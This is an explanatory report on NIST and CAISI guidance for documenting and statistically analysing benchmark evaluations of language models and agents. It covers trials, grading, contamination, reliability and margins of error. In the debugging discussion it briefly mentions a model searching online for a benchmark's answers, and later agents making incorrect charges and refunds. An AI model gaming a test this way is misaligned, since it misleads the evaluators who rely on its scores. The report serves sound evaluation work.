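Even then, "shall" applies only to developers that claim to conform or that must conform under a law or contract. But an outsider could show that a claim to conform is false, which is hardly possible for a claim to follow Measure 2.1.

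### Comments on the outlines

Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than two million public AI models, sent detailed comments on the TEVV outline. It praised NIST for not prescribing methods but asked for more guidance on validity and reliability, including accepted thresholds, confidence intervals and measures of how often human graders agree. The two positions are compatible, since a standard can let evaluators choose their tests and still specify how to report the results.

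Hugging Face's strongest point was about contamination, or overlap between test questions and training data. It asked NIST to treat contamination as a threat to validity and to recommend regular checks, a way to report leaks, and criteria for retiring old benchmarks. It cited an analysis in which about 3% of benchmark questions could be found in public sources, and performance fell by 15% without the leak. The 15% presumably refers to the leaked questions alone, because three leaked questions on a 100-question test can add at most three points to the score. Even a small overall effect can reverse the ranking of two models with nearly equal scores, so the record should give the number of leaked questions.

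Hugging Face also asked NIST to build on model cards and dataset cards instead of creating a parallel system, and to require results in a form that both people and software can read. The company has an interest in this because its own site relies on such cards, but the request is sensible. If both firms in the earlier comparison published the number of trials in a standard machine-readable field, a customer's software could flag the difference between five tries and one.

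The US Chamber of Commerce was broadly supportive. In *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, Richards (2025) commended the process as science-based and open to industry's practical experience.

The main objection to the documentation outline concerned its scope. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The Center found several research frameworks for documenting whole systems and urged NIST to commit to covering them in future work. It also wanted clearer advice on what to document first and how to adapt the templates to an organization's size.

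NIST had explained in the outline that researchers have studied system documentation less thoroughly, and that it would be a natural later extension. That is a fair reason to postpone a full template, but a weaker one for omitting the basics. A bank, for example, can record which model, filters and instructions its chatbot used on the day of a test without more research.

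## The draft practices for benchmark evaluations, 2026

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, centers on prompts, trials and grading, which were missing from NIST's outline on datasets and models. CAISI released the initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The draft is voluntary, like the rest of NIST's guidance, but it comes closest to explaining what the firm with the 75% score should have written down.

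In an automated benchmark evaluation, software grades the answers. The grader may be a program that compares answers with a key, or another language model. The draft also covers AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser and take a series of steps toward a goal.

The draft is mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and third-party evaluators, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's notice announcing it. NIST expects the draft to also benefit readers of evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

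CAISI focuses on capabilities, meaning how well a model can do a task, but writes that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. It leaves out other kinds of evaluation, such as experiments with human participants. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. In January it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other methods, and in November it released a draft on uplift studies.

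NIST does not appear to have published a revised or final version of NIST AI 800-2 by early December 2026. *Best Practice* (2026), which government AI institutes wrote in July for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still treated the initial draft as current.

The draft has nine practices in three groups. The network's guide covers the same steps as the first six and refers readers to NIST's draft for more detail. It is often more concrete about what an evaluator should write down.

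### Objectives and benchmarks

Under Practice 1.1, evaluators define their objective before they choose a test. The network advises them to specify why they are running the evaluation, what concept they want to measure, and anything that concept excludes. The bank from the earlier examples might want to choose between two models for its chatbot, and the concept could be the ability to answer customers' questions about fees in English, with other languages excluded. Writing this down first prevents the bank from redefining the concept after a disappointing result.

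The objective also affects which statistic to report. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), CAISI notes that a high-stakes risk assessment may focus on best-case or worst-case behavior, and it labels measuring worst-case behavior an emerging practice. Suppose the chatbot quotes the right fee in 99% of conversations. That average is enough for a manager who wants to estimate the number of complaints. The bank's lawyers would want to know how serious the errors in the other 1% are, because overstating a fee by $5 is much less serious than promising a customer a free mortgage.

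Practice 1.2 covers choosing benchmarks that meet the objective. For each candidate, the network recommends documenting what the benchmark claims to measure and how well the evidence supports that claim. Evaluators should also record whether the benchmark measures the concept directly, measures something related, or predicts a result they care about. The firm's 100 general-knowledge questions would be at best loosely related to bank fees.

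The evaluator also considers the benchmark's difficulty. If every leading model scores between 97% and 99%, the benchmark is "saturated" and will not help the bank choose. The evaluator then considers the number and variety of items, and the risk that the items were in a model's training data.

NIST AI 800-2 covers the risk of contamination under choosing a benchmark, which every evaluator has to do. That is a better place for it than under fairness and bias, where NIST put it in the Generative AI Profile.

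### Settings, code, runs and bugs

Practice 2.1 covers the protocol, the full procedure for giving items to a model and scoring its answers. CAISI discusses four principles for designing it: comparability between models, similarity to real use (external validity), cost control, and performance optimization (adjusting the setup until the model does as well as it can).

Comparing models fairly can conflict with getting the best performance from each. If two models get identical prompts, the wording may suit one better, but if each gets its own prompt, the gap between their scores may come from the prompts. The network recommends that grading always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

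CAISI wants evaluators to document the protocol's settings. The table below describes the main ones, drawing on the network's guide, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* for internet access, and The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) for agent settings.

| Setting | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|
| Sampling parameters | How much randomness the model may use in choosing words, and why |
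| Reasoning effort | How much the model may "think" before it answers |
| Provider | Which company ran the model, and any known details of its setup |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on, and any attempts to get around them |
| Prompt | The template for presenting each item |
| Internet access | Whether the model could go online |
| Agent software and limits | The program around the model; its budget of text, time and money; when it has to stop |
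| Number of items | How many, and how the evaluator chose that number |
| Trials per item | How many attempts the model gets |
| Grader | A program or a model, its scoring rules, and how well it agrees with people |
| Combining trials | Whether an item counts as correct after any success, a majority of successes, or on average |
| Combining items | Average or worst-case performance |

The network notes that the same model may have materially different capabilities when run by different providers, for instance because one has compressed the model's parameters to save money. A model's answers can also vary when the evaluator sets randomness to zero, so repeated trials can still be useful at that setting.

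The rule for combining repeated trials can change a score more than the choice of model does. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, and the firm asks every question three times. On average, the model will score 98% if one correct answer is enough, 84% if at least two must be correct, 75% if the firm averages the trials, and 42% if all three must be correct.

When evaluators optimize a protocol, the network recommends recording every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including for settings they later dropped. It also advises against adjusting prompts on the questions used for the final score. If a firm tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck.

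To avoid this, the network suggests using roughly 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final test. If the firm with 100 questions kept only 25 for the final test, the standard error of a 75% score would double from about 4.3 to 8.7 percentage points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. The firm could reasonably tune on 20 questions and test on 80, as long as it documented the split.

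Practice 2.2 covers the code that runs the evaluation, and the most important thing to record is the code's version. Once the firm corrects the grading program that rejected "0.5", for example, the same answers score 83% instead of 75%. Without version numbers, a reader could mistake the correction for an improvement in the model.

Practice 2.3 covers running the test and tracking the results. The network recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It also recommends labeling each run as debugging, development or final. Without these labels, a firm that runs a benchmark six times while fixing its code could be unable to tell a year later which of the six scores it published.

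Practice 2.4 covers debugging. The evaluator notes each problem, its likely effect and whether anyone reran the affected part of the test. Some problems are ordinary software faults, but the model can cause others. The network gives the example of a model that searches online for a benchmark's answers. Evaluators can catch this by reading a sample of the model's answers, but a high score alone would not reveal it.

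### Aggregate scores, item-level results and transcripts

Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis. CAISI identifies two sources of random variation: the model's changing answers and the choice of items. It warns that an analysis may omit other sources, such as prompt format, so the evaluator should state which sources the reported uncertainty includes. NIST has published the mathematics separately.

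Practice 3.2, on sharing evaluation details and data, matters most to outsiders, because a firm can document every setting under Practice 2.1 without publishing them. The protocol settings are the obvious details to share, since readers need them to interpret the score.

The data can come in three levels of detail. For a test with 100 questions and five trials per question, they would look like this:

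| Level | What readers get | What they can check | Status in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | One or more overall scores | How models rank overall | Evaluators should "consider" reporting these together with item-level results |
| Item-level results | A score for each of the 100 questions | Weak subjects, and the effect of leaked or faulty questions | As above |
| Transcripts | The full text of 500 attempts | Grading mistakes, cheating, refusals and misunderstandings | Emerging practice |

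Item-level results let readers calculate the score they need. If 20 of the 100 questions are about money, and the model gets nine of those and 66 of the other 80 right, it scores 45% on money and 75% overall. The bank would care more about the money score, but could not work it out from the overall score. If three questions later turned out to have wrong answers in the key, any reader with the questions and the item-level results could remove those three and recalculate.

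CAISI only asks evaluators to "consider" reporting item-level results, so a firm could discuss them briefly, publish only the average, and still follow the guidance. CAISI could ask for more without much burden on evaluators, because the scoring program has to grade each item before it can calculate an average. Publishing 100 more numbers has almost no downside unless they would reveal something sensitive.

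Transcripts are records of each attempt, including the prompts, the answers and, for an agent, its use of tools. The Princeton University researchers used a language model to check agents' transcripts from a customer-service benchmark against a set of rules, such as charging the right amount. They found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which they could not have learned from the final accuracy scores alone.

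The researchers therefore asked CAISI to describe releasing transcripts as necessary for meaningful evaluation of an agent's safety and compliance, as well as useful for reproducing results. Evaluators do need transcripts for this kind of check, but publishing them would usually reveal the test questions, which evaluators may have good reasons to withhold.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), suggests a compromise: different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the system's developer. For example, a firm could publish transcripts for ten of its questions and let an outside laboratory inspect the rest.

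The label "emerging" means that few evaluators may follow a practice yet. It resembles the "aspirational" label that SIIA wanted in the misuse guidance. The labels in NIST AI 800-2 are provisional, since NIST asked commenters which practices were emerging and which were established. For now, a firm that withholds its transcripts can point out that CAISI does not treat releasing them as settled practice, but it would have a harder time defending a report that left out the number of trials.

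Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should qualify claims about their results so that the claims go no further than the evidence. For example, a test of 100 short questions in English is too narrow to support the claim "The model has excellent general knowledge", but it can support "The model answered 75 of these 100 questions correctly at least once in five attempts".

### The 75% score as a full report

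Firm A, which gave its model five tries at each question, could follow the draft by writing a report like this one. All the details are invented.

> We ran this evaluation to compare models for office staff who need short factual answers. It excludes conversations and languages other than English. We used General Knowledge 100, version 1.2, which has 100 short-answer questions written by teachers, because our staff ask similar questions. Our own evaluation team tested Model A, version 3.1, from March 2 to 4, 2026, on our own servers, with its usual safeguards and no tools or internet access. The prompt was "Answer in a few words," followed by the question. We tried three prompts on 20 other questions and kept the best (Appendix 1 has all three). We used a temperature of 0.7 (moderate randomness) and the default reasoning effort. We ran five trials per question and counted a question as correct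 if any trial succeeded. A grading program, version 2.0, compared each answer with a list of accepted answers. Staff checked 100 of its 500 decisions and agreed with all of them. The first run stopped after 40 questions because of a server fault, so we discarded it and started again. The model got 75% of questions correct (95% interval: 66.5% to 83.5%). On single attempts, it was right 121 times out of 500, or 24% (20% to 28%). The intervals do not cover changes to the prompt. Six of the questions were in the training data, and the model got credit for all six. Without them, its score is 69 out of 94, or 73%. We conclude that with five attempts, the model can answer about three-quarters of questions like these. People who ask once should expect a correct answer about a quarter of the time. Appendix 2 has the results for each question, and Appendix 3 has the transcripts for ten questions.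 We are withholding the other transcripts to keep the questions out of future training data.

The next table compares the report with the record checklist.

| Checklist point | Most relevant practices | In firm A's report |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system and version | 2.1, 2.3 | Complete |
| Test items and their source | 1.2 | Described; the full questions are not public |
| Prompts and tools | 2.1 | Complete |
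| Sampling settings and number of trials | 2.1 | Complete |
| Grading method | 2.1, 2.4 | Described, with a check by staff |
| Results with uncertainty | 3.1, 3.2 | Complete, with results for each question |
| Known limits, including overlap with training data | 1.2, 3.3 | Complete for overlap; brief on other limits |
| Who tested and when | None has the tester as its subject; run dates fit under 2.3 | Complete |

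The three-line record that arguably satisfied Measure 2.1 of the AI RMF covered almost none of this. The longer report would take perhaps an afternoon to write, because the firm must already have chosen the prompt, settings and scoring rule before running the test. Checking for overlap and reading 100 graded answers would take longer.

With the report, a customer can also compare firm A's 24% with the 70% that firm B's model scored with one attempt per question, and choose B. Firm A could probably have followed the draft without publishing the 24%, since it had disclosed the five-trial rule, but a careful customer would then at least have known to ask for it.

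The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adapts the steps in Practices 1.1 to 2.4 for third-party evaluators, but its guide does not cover how to interpret results. ISED applies the reporting advice to more than automated tests, asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and links to a report template from CAISI.

### Repeated trials and reliability

NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received, so outsiders mostly have to rely on those that commenters posted themselves. Four Princeton University researchers posted the most detailed technical criticism. They welcomed the draft's structure but argued that benchmark evaluations focus too much on accuracy and neglect reliability.

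The evidence comes from tests of 14 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models as agents in more than 500 benchmark runs. The tests ran each task five times and used 12 measures of reliability. An agent often got different results on the same task under the same conditions. Agents often handled technical failures well, such as a timed-out connection, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Most could not predict which tasks they would get right.

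The researchers also compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. The study predates 2026 models, so its figures may not apply to current agents, but the problem it identifies with single runs doesn't depend on which models are current.

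A report that contained only average scores could make two very different models look identical. Suppose two models both average 75% on 100 questions over five trials. The first gets the same 75 questions right every time. The second has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, so it gets only about 24 of them right in all five trials. The bank could send the 25 questions the first model gets wrong to a human employee, but it would not know which questions to send for the second.

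The Princeton researchers therefore want CAISI to make reliability a separate evaluation objective and repeated runs a basic requirement. Evaluators would also reword prompts, introduce technical faults, and ask agents how confident they are. Reports would include how much results vary between runs on each task and how severe the failures are, since issuing a refund in the wrong format is less serious than deleting a customer's account.

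CAISI had already covered part of this. The draft lists the number of trials per item as a protocol setting, and its section on statistics treats variation in a model's answers as a source of uncertainty. CAISI also discusses sensitivity to prompts and how to measure worst-case behavior. But the researchers say it presents the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and it does not ask evaluators to record an agent's confidence.

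The cost of repeated trials is a fair reason for some flexibility. Asking 100 short questions five times is cheap, but if each task takes an agent several hours and costs $50, five runs of 100 tasks cost $25,000 instead of $5,000. An evaluator could run every task once and repeat a random 20 of them four more times, for a total of $9,000. This would give a rough idea of how consistent the agent is. The final version could reasonably recommend repeated trials by default and ask evaluators who run only one trial to explain why.

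Another Princeton finding is relevant to debugging. Some tasks in the customer-service benchmark had grading errors, so an agent that was confident and right could be scored as overconfident. When the researchers left out the tasks with known errors, almost all of the agents' scores for predicting their own success improved. Evaluators who measure reliability therefore need to check the answer key even more carefully than those who measure only accuracy.

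The Box Commons noted that evaluations increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asked CAISI to acknowledge readers without technical training. NIST's notice does mention business decision-makers and procurement specialists, but an insurer would still struggle with a table of sampling parameters. That is a good reason to put the qualified claim from Practice 3.3 at the top of a report.

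### Civil rights and the choice of what to test

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups were more concerned with Practices 1.1 and 1.2. The groups included EPIC and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had also commented on earlier NIST drafts. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), they supported the effort to make evaluations consistent but argued that a well-run test can miss the most important harms if testing for discrimination isn't one of its objectives.

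NFHA had tried the draft on several language models that recommended houses to potential buyers, to see whether they created or amplified racial bias or steered buyers toward particular areas. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure and why. It also found two practical problems with its own evaluation. The automated scoring missed invented answers and faults in the prompt template, which people found by reading the raw data, and the evaluation could break if the provider withdrew the language model that did the grading.

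The NFHA letter's observations are useful for record keeping. An evaluator should document the grading model's version as carefully as the tested model's, and plan for replacing it. The letter is much weaker as evidence of discrimination, because NFHA does not give the number of models, prompts or trials, or the size of any disparity. A reader could fill in very little of the record checklist from it.

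The groups want the objectives of evaluations for high-stakes uses, such as housing, lending and employment, to include testing for two kinds of discrimination. "Disparate treatment" means a system responds differently to otherwise identical requests from people in different protected classes, such as race or religion. "Disparate impact" means its outcomes are worse for one of those classes. Evaluators would document whether a chosen benchmark can detect such differences and would report results separately for each class. The groups also asked for monitoring after release, advice on what to do when a test reveals harm, and public benchmarks for these fields.

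Several of the requests use the word "require", but CAISI cannot require anything in voluntary guidance. Others fall outside the draft's scope, such as monitoring a product after release, which is not a benchmark evaluation. NIST already accepts that benchmarks need to be used alongside other methods. The draft covers contamination, but NFHA's point about benchmarks that were never designed to detect discrimination is separate, because a model can do well on them whether or not it has seen the questions.

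The request about disparate treatment would fit easily in CAISI's draft under worst-case behavior, which Practice 1.1 already covers. An evaluator could ask a model for the same housing advice hundreds of times, changing only the buyer's stated race, and have a program compare the neighborhoods the model recommends. The political obstacle may be larger than the technical one, since the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. Neutral wording about results for different groups of users, like the "disaggregated" results in NIST's documentation outline, might have a better chance.

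Such a test would also need the repeated trials that the Princeton researchers asked for. A model that chooses its words partly at random may recommend different neighborhoods to the same buyer from one trial to the next. If an evaluator ran only one trial for each buyer, a difference between two buyers could be due to chance, and identical answers could hide a consistent bias.

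## How to report uncertainty in a benchmark score, 2026

Under NIST's draft benchmark practices, an evaluator states which sources of random variation a margin of error covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) explains how to calculate that margin and distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as a single accuracy figure. NIST published the final research report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. Following it is voluntary.

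### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of items. Generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of similar items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where only the fixed items matter. A mathematics teacher, by contrast, usually wants to know whether students could solve other problems of the same kind.

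Suppose a benchmark has *n* items and the evaluator runs *k* trials on each. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model answers item *i* correctly on any one trial. In symbols:

- Benchmark accuracy is *B* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*.
- Generalized accuracy is *G* = E[*p*], the average of *p* over every item in the population.

Evaluators usually estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy as the share of correct answers among all *n* × *k* trials, so the score is the same for either, but the margin of error differs. The margin for benchmark accuracy must account for the model answering the same items differently if tested again. The margin for generalized accuracy must also account for chance in which items were included in the benchmark.

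Both margins depend on two variances. *W* is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over the items, and it is large when the model is inconsistent on individual items. *S* is the variance of *p* between items, and it is large when some items are much harder than others. If the items and trials are independent, the standard errors follow from formulas that Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, set out:

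- For benchmark accuracy, the standard error is √(*W* / *nk*).
- For generalized accuracy, it is √((*S* + *W*/*k*) / *n*).

A model that always answers 50 of 100 items correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 50 has an expected score of 75%. *W* is the average of 0 for each item it always gets right and 0.25 for each of the others, which is 0.125. Every *p* is 0.25 away from the mean of 0.75, so *S* is 0.25², or 0.0625.

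| Trials per item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 0.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 2.5 points |

More trials shrink the standard error for benchmark accuracy toward zero because *k* divides everything in its formula. In the formula for generalized accuracy, *k* divides only *W*, so the standard error never falls below √(0.0625 / 100), or 2.5 points. This limit remains because repeating the same 100 items can't show whether they were unusually easy. If the evaluator instead collected the same 500 answers from 500 different items, the standard error for generalized accuracy would be about 1.9 points instead of 3.0.

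### How many trials are worth running

With one trial per item, the standard error for generalized accuracy depends only on the score and the number of items, so it matches the 4.3 points in the record checklist. The model in the earlier example on variance also scored 75% but was inconsistent on only 10 of its 100 questions. Its standard error is the same 4.3 points for generalized accuracy but only 1.6 for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who runs one trial per item cannot distinguish these two models and therefore cannot calculate the correct margin for benchmark accuracy. Five trials per item would reduce the more consistent model's standard error for generalized accuracy only from 4.3 to 4.1 points.

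Real benchmarks may resemble that second case more closely. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, five times each with two different prompts. On average, a model either always passed or always failed about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for generalized accuracy by at most 14%, compared with 42% in the 50-and-50 example. However, they used a low randomness setting, and they expect repetition to matter more on tests with many problems of medium difficulty.

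They also give a formula for the best number of trials per item when new items cost money: √((*W*/*S*) × (cost of an item / cost of an answer)). If writing and checking a question costs 50 times as much as one answer, the 50-and-50 model needs ten trials per item. With the same costs, LeetCode needs roughly four, because they measured its *W*/*S* at about 0.28.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Anthropic's Miller (2024) advises against setting a model's randomness to zero to avoid repeated trials, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At normal randomness, a single run of 100 such questions has a standard error of 5 points for generalized accuracy, and many trials would reduce it to 2.9. At zero randomness, the model always gives its likelier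 answer, so the standard error stays at 5 points however often the evaluator repeats the test.

A common mistake is to treat repeated answers as separate items. For the 50-and-50 model, pooling 500 answers produces a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.9 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy (1.6) and too small for generalized accuracy (3.0). On the LeetCode problems, the pooled intervals were wrong by a factor of about two in each direction. With intervals suited to generalized accuracy, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors in the ranking were too close to separate.

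Firm A's hypothetical report in the previous section has the same fault. Its interval of 20% to 28% for single attempts treats the 500 attempts as independent, which is correct only if all 100 questions are equally hard for the model. The firm should have calculated the interval from the average scores of the 100 questions.

### Generalized linear mixed models

NIST AI 800-3 also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is well established in biostatistics and educational testing but rare in AI evaluation. The evaluator fits one equation to the answers of many language models at once. A simple version works like this:

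1. Convert probabilities to log-odds. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. Log-odds can take any value, so adding effects together never produces a probability above 100%.

2. Explain each log-odds by the model and the item. For model *m* and item *i*, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θₘ − δᵢ, where θₘ is the model's capability and δᵢ is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has an even chance.

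3. Treat difficulty as a random effect. Instead of estimating 100 unrelated difficulties, the evaluator assumes that they come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The word "mixed" refers to the combination of fixed effects, here the capabilities, with random ones. The distribution also stands in for the wider population of items.

4. Fit the equation to all the answers. This produces an estimate of each model's capability, of σ, and of each item's difficulty.

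5. Convert back to accuracy. The evaluator averages the model's probability of success over the whole distribution of difficulty. If θ is 1.1 and σ is 2, the model has a 75% chance on an item of average difficulty but a generalized accuracy of about 66%, because it loses more on the hard items than it gains on the easy ones.

CAISI used the equation in step 2 to place 35 models on one scale in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Each additional 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so the fitted odds for GPT-5.5 are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance.

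A GLMM requires extra assumptions. The simple version assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve and that an item is equally hard for any two models of the same capability. The second assumption fails if one model is better at chemistry and another at physics. An evaluator can relax it by adding a term for each combination of model and item, but then needs more data to fit the GLMM. The GLMM also fits the 50-and-50 model badly, because an item that this model always answers correctly has infinite log-odds, and the item difficulties form two clusters instead of a bell curve.

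### The study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the study. For benchmark accuracy, the simplest method (the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n*) produced intervals that were much too wide. For generalized accuracy, the same method was valid but imprecise. Averaging several trials per item narrowed the intervals, and the GLMM narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether an evaluator reports a clear winner from the same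 answers can depend on which accuracy they measure.

The GLMM's advantage holds when the model is "well specified", meaning that its assumptions fit the data. The researchers can guarantee this in a simulation because they generate the data. On a real benchmark nobody knows the true generalized accuracy, so a narrower interval could come from better use of the data or from assumptions that don't fit it.

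The GLMM's most useful output may be its estimates of question difficulty. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than the physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

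The models also averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about tables of penguins and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent on each question (a smaller *W*), but their scores varied more between questions (a larger *S*). Extra trials would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the penguin score, which can't be seen from the averages alone.

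According to *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a third-party summary, NIST's researchers favor GLMMs in situations such as small benchmarks, tests of many models, and studies of item difficulty or sources of variation. A firm testing one model on 100 questions has little reason to use a GLMM, because the two standard-error formulas are enough.

### What to record

NIST's researchers want evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. A record should therefore name the quantity that the evaluator estimated, the method, the assumptions behind it and the number of trials. For the 50-and-50 model, that takes a few sentences:

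> The model answered correctly in 75% of 500 trials (five trials on each of 100 questions). The standard error is 1.6 percentage points for accuracy on these questions and 3.0 for accuracy on similar questions. We calculated both from the average score on each question. We assumed that the trials were independent and that the questions were a random sample of those our teachers would write.

If the evaluator fits a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), the record also needs the equation, the list of AI models included in the fit, and any checks of the assumptions. The list matters because adding or removing an AI model can change the estimated difficulty of an item, and therefore the estimated capabilities of the other models.

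NIST's own reports do not always make clear which quantity a score estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the model a score of 39.3 ± 2.9 on 285 hacking challenges. The captions describe the error bars as standard errors but do not specify the kind of accuracy. The reported error is consistent with generalized accuracy and one trial per challenge, since √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) is 2.9 points. Readers would not have to infer this if the caption stated it.

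The same table gives GPT-5.5 a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on 30 mathematics problems. The formula gives an uncertainty of zero because the model answered every problem correctly, but a perfect score on 30 problems doesn't prove that it would never miss a similar one. The 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 9.5%, the same as the limit on the leak rate after 30 red-team attempts that cause no leak. In such cases, evaluators should use a method suited to extreme scores and name it.

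### Comparing two models

A customer usually wants to know whether one model is better than another, and the models' separate margins of error are a poor guide to that. On GPQA-Diamond, CAISI's assessment gives 95.5 ± 1.5 for GPT-5.5 and 91.4 ± 2.0 for GLM-5.2, a difference of 4.1 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of √(1.5² + 2.0²), or 2.5 points, and a 95% interval of about −0.8 to 9.0, so it could be due to chance.

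But both models answered the same questions, and questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. If their scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the standard error would fall to 1.8 points and the interval would run from about 0.6 to 7.6, so GPT-5.5 would be significantly better. Miller recommends this paired comparison and advises evaluators to publish the paired standard errors and correlations. Readers with item-level results could calculate these themselves.

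Repeated trials also help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, once the questions are paired, inconsistent answers usually add more noise than the choice of questions. The LeetCode result differs because Zhou and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a single model's score, which includes the full effect of differences in question difficulty, while a paired comparison largely cancels them. On a 164-question programming benchmark, Wang estimates that the smallest gap an unpaired test can detect between two typical models is about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

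### When the model misleads

Researchers disagree about which kind of accuracy evaluators should estimate. Wang argues that most evaluators care about an underlying ability, so it is rarely appropriate to ignore uncertainty from the choice of questions. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) defends accuracy on the fixed benchmark as the right target for reporting performance on a published test or comparing two models on the same problems. Ye's extreme case is a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 50% on every run, so its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, yet the usual formula gives a standard error of 5 percentage points on 100 problems. Reporting the uncertainty for both kinds of accuracy would settle most of the dispute with almost no extra work, provided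 the evaluator ran at least two trials per item.

Treating related questions as independent can make the standard error too small. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong, so they provide less information than ten unrelated questions. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, and nearly doubled it on a benchmark that asks the same questions in several languages. The record should include the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

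GLMMs also have problems. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested close relatives of the equation above under 18,000 simulated conditions. The estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their capabilities did not follow a bell curve. Twenty-two leading models are few compared with the number of people who take a typical exam, and their capabilities may well cluster together. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) adds that the simple version needs evidence that one underlying ability drives most of the answers. Evaluators can supply that evidence, and outsiders can check it, only if someone keeps the result for each item.

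With AI agents, the software around the model (the scaffold) is another source of variation. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) included scaffolds in a statistical mixed model and measured how reliably agent benchmarks rank what they test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1, because each benchmark included only two or three scaffolds. An evaluator who tested one scaffold should claim a result for that system, not for the model in general.

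The assumption that benchmark items are a random sample from a wider population is the hardest to defend. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent public LeetCode problems and call the idea of a wider population behind them an idealization. GPQA-Diamond contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. "Similar questions" would have to pass the same filter, and few people outside the project will ask such questions. A standard error for generalized accuracy has no clear meaning until the evaluator describes the population.

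The choice of population can also matter more than the margin of error. On the benchmarks its developer reported, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests, it matched a model released eight months earlier. No formula based on *W* and *S* would have covered that gap, because *W* and *S* describe only variation within one set of items.

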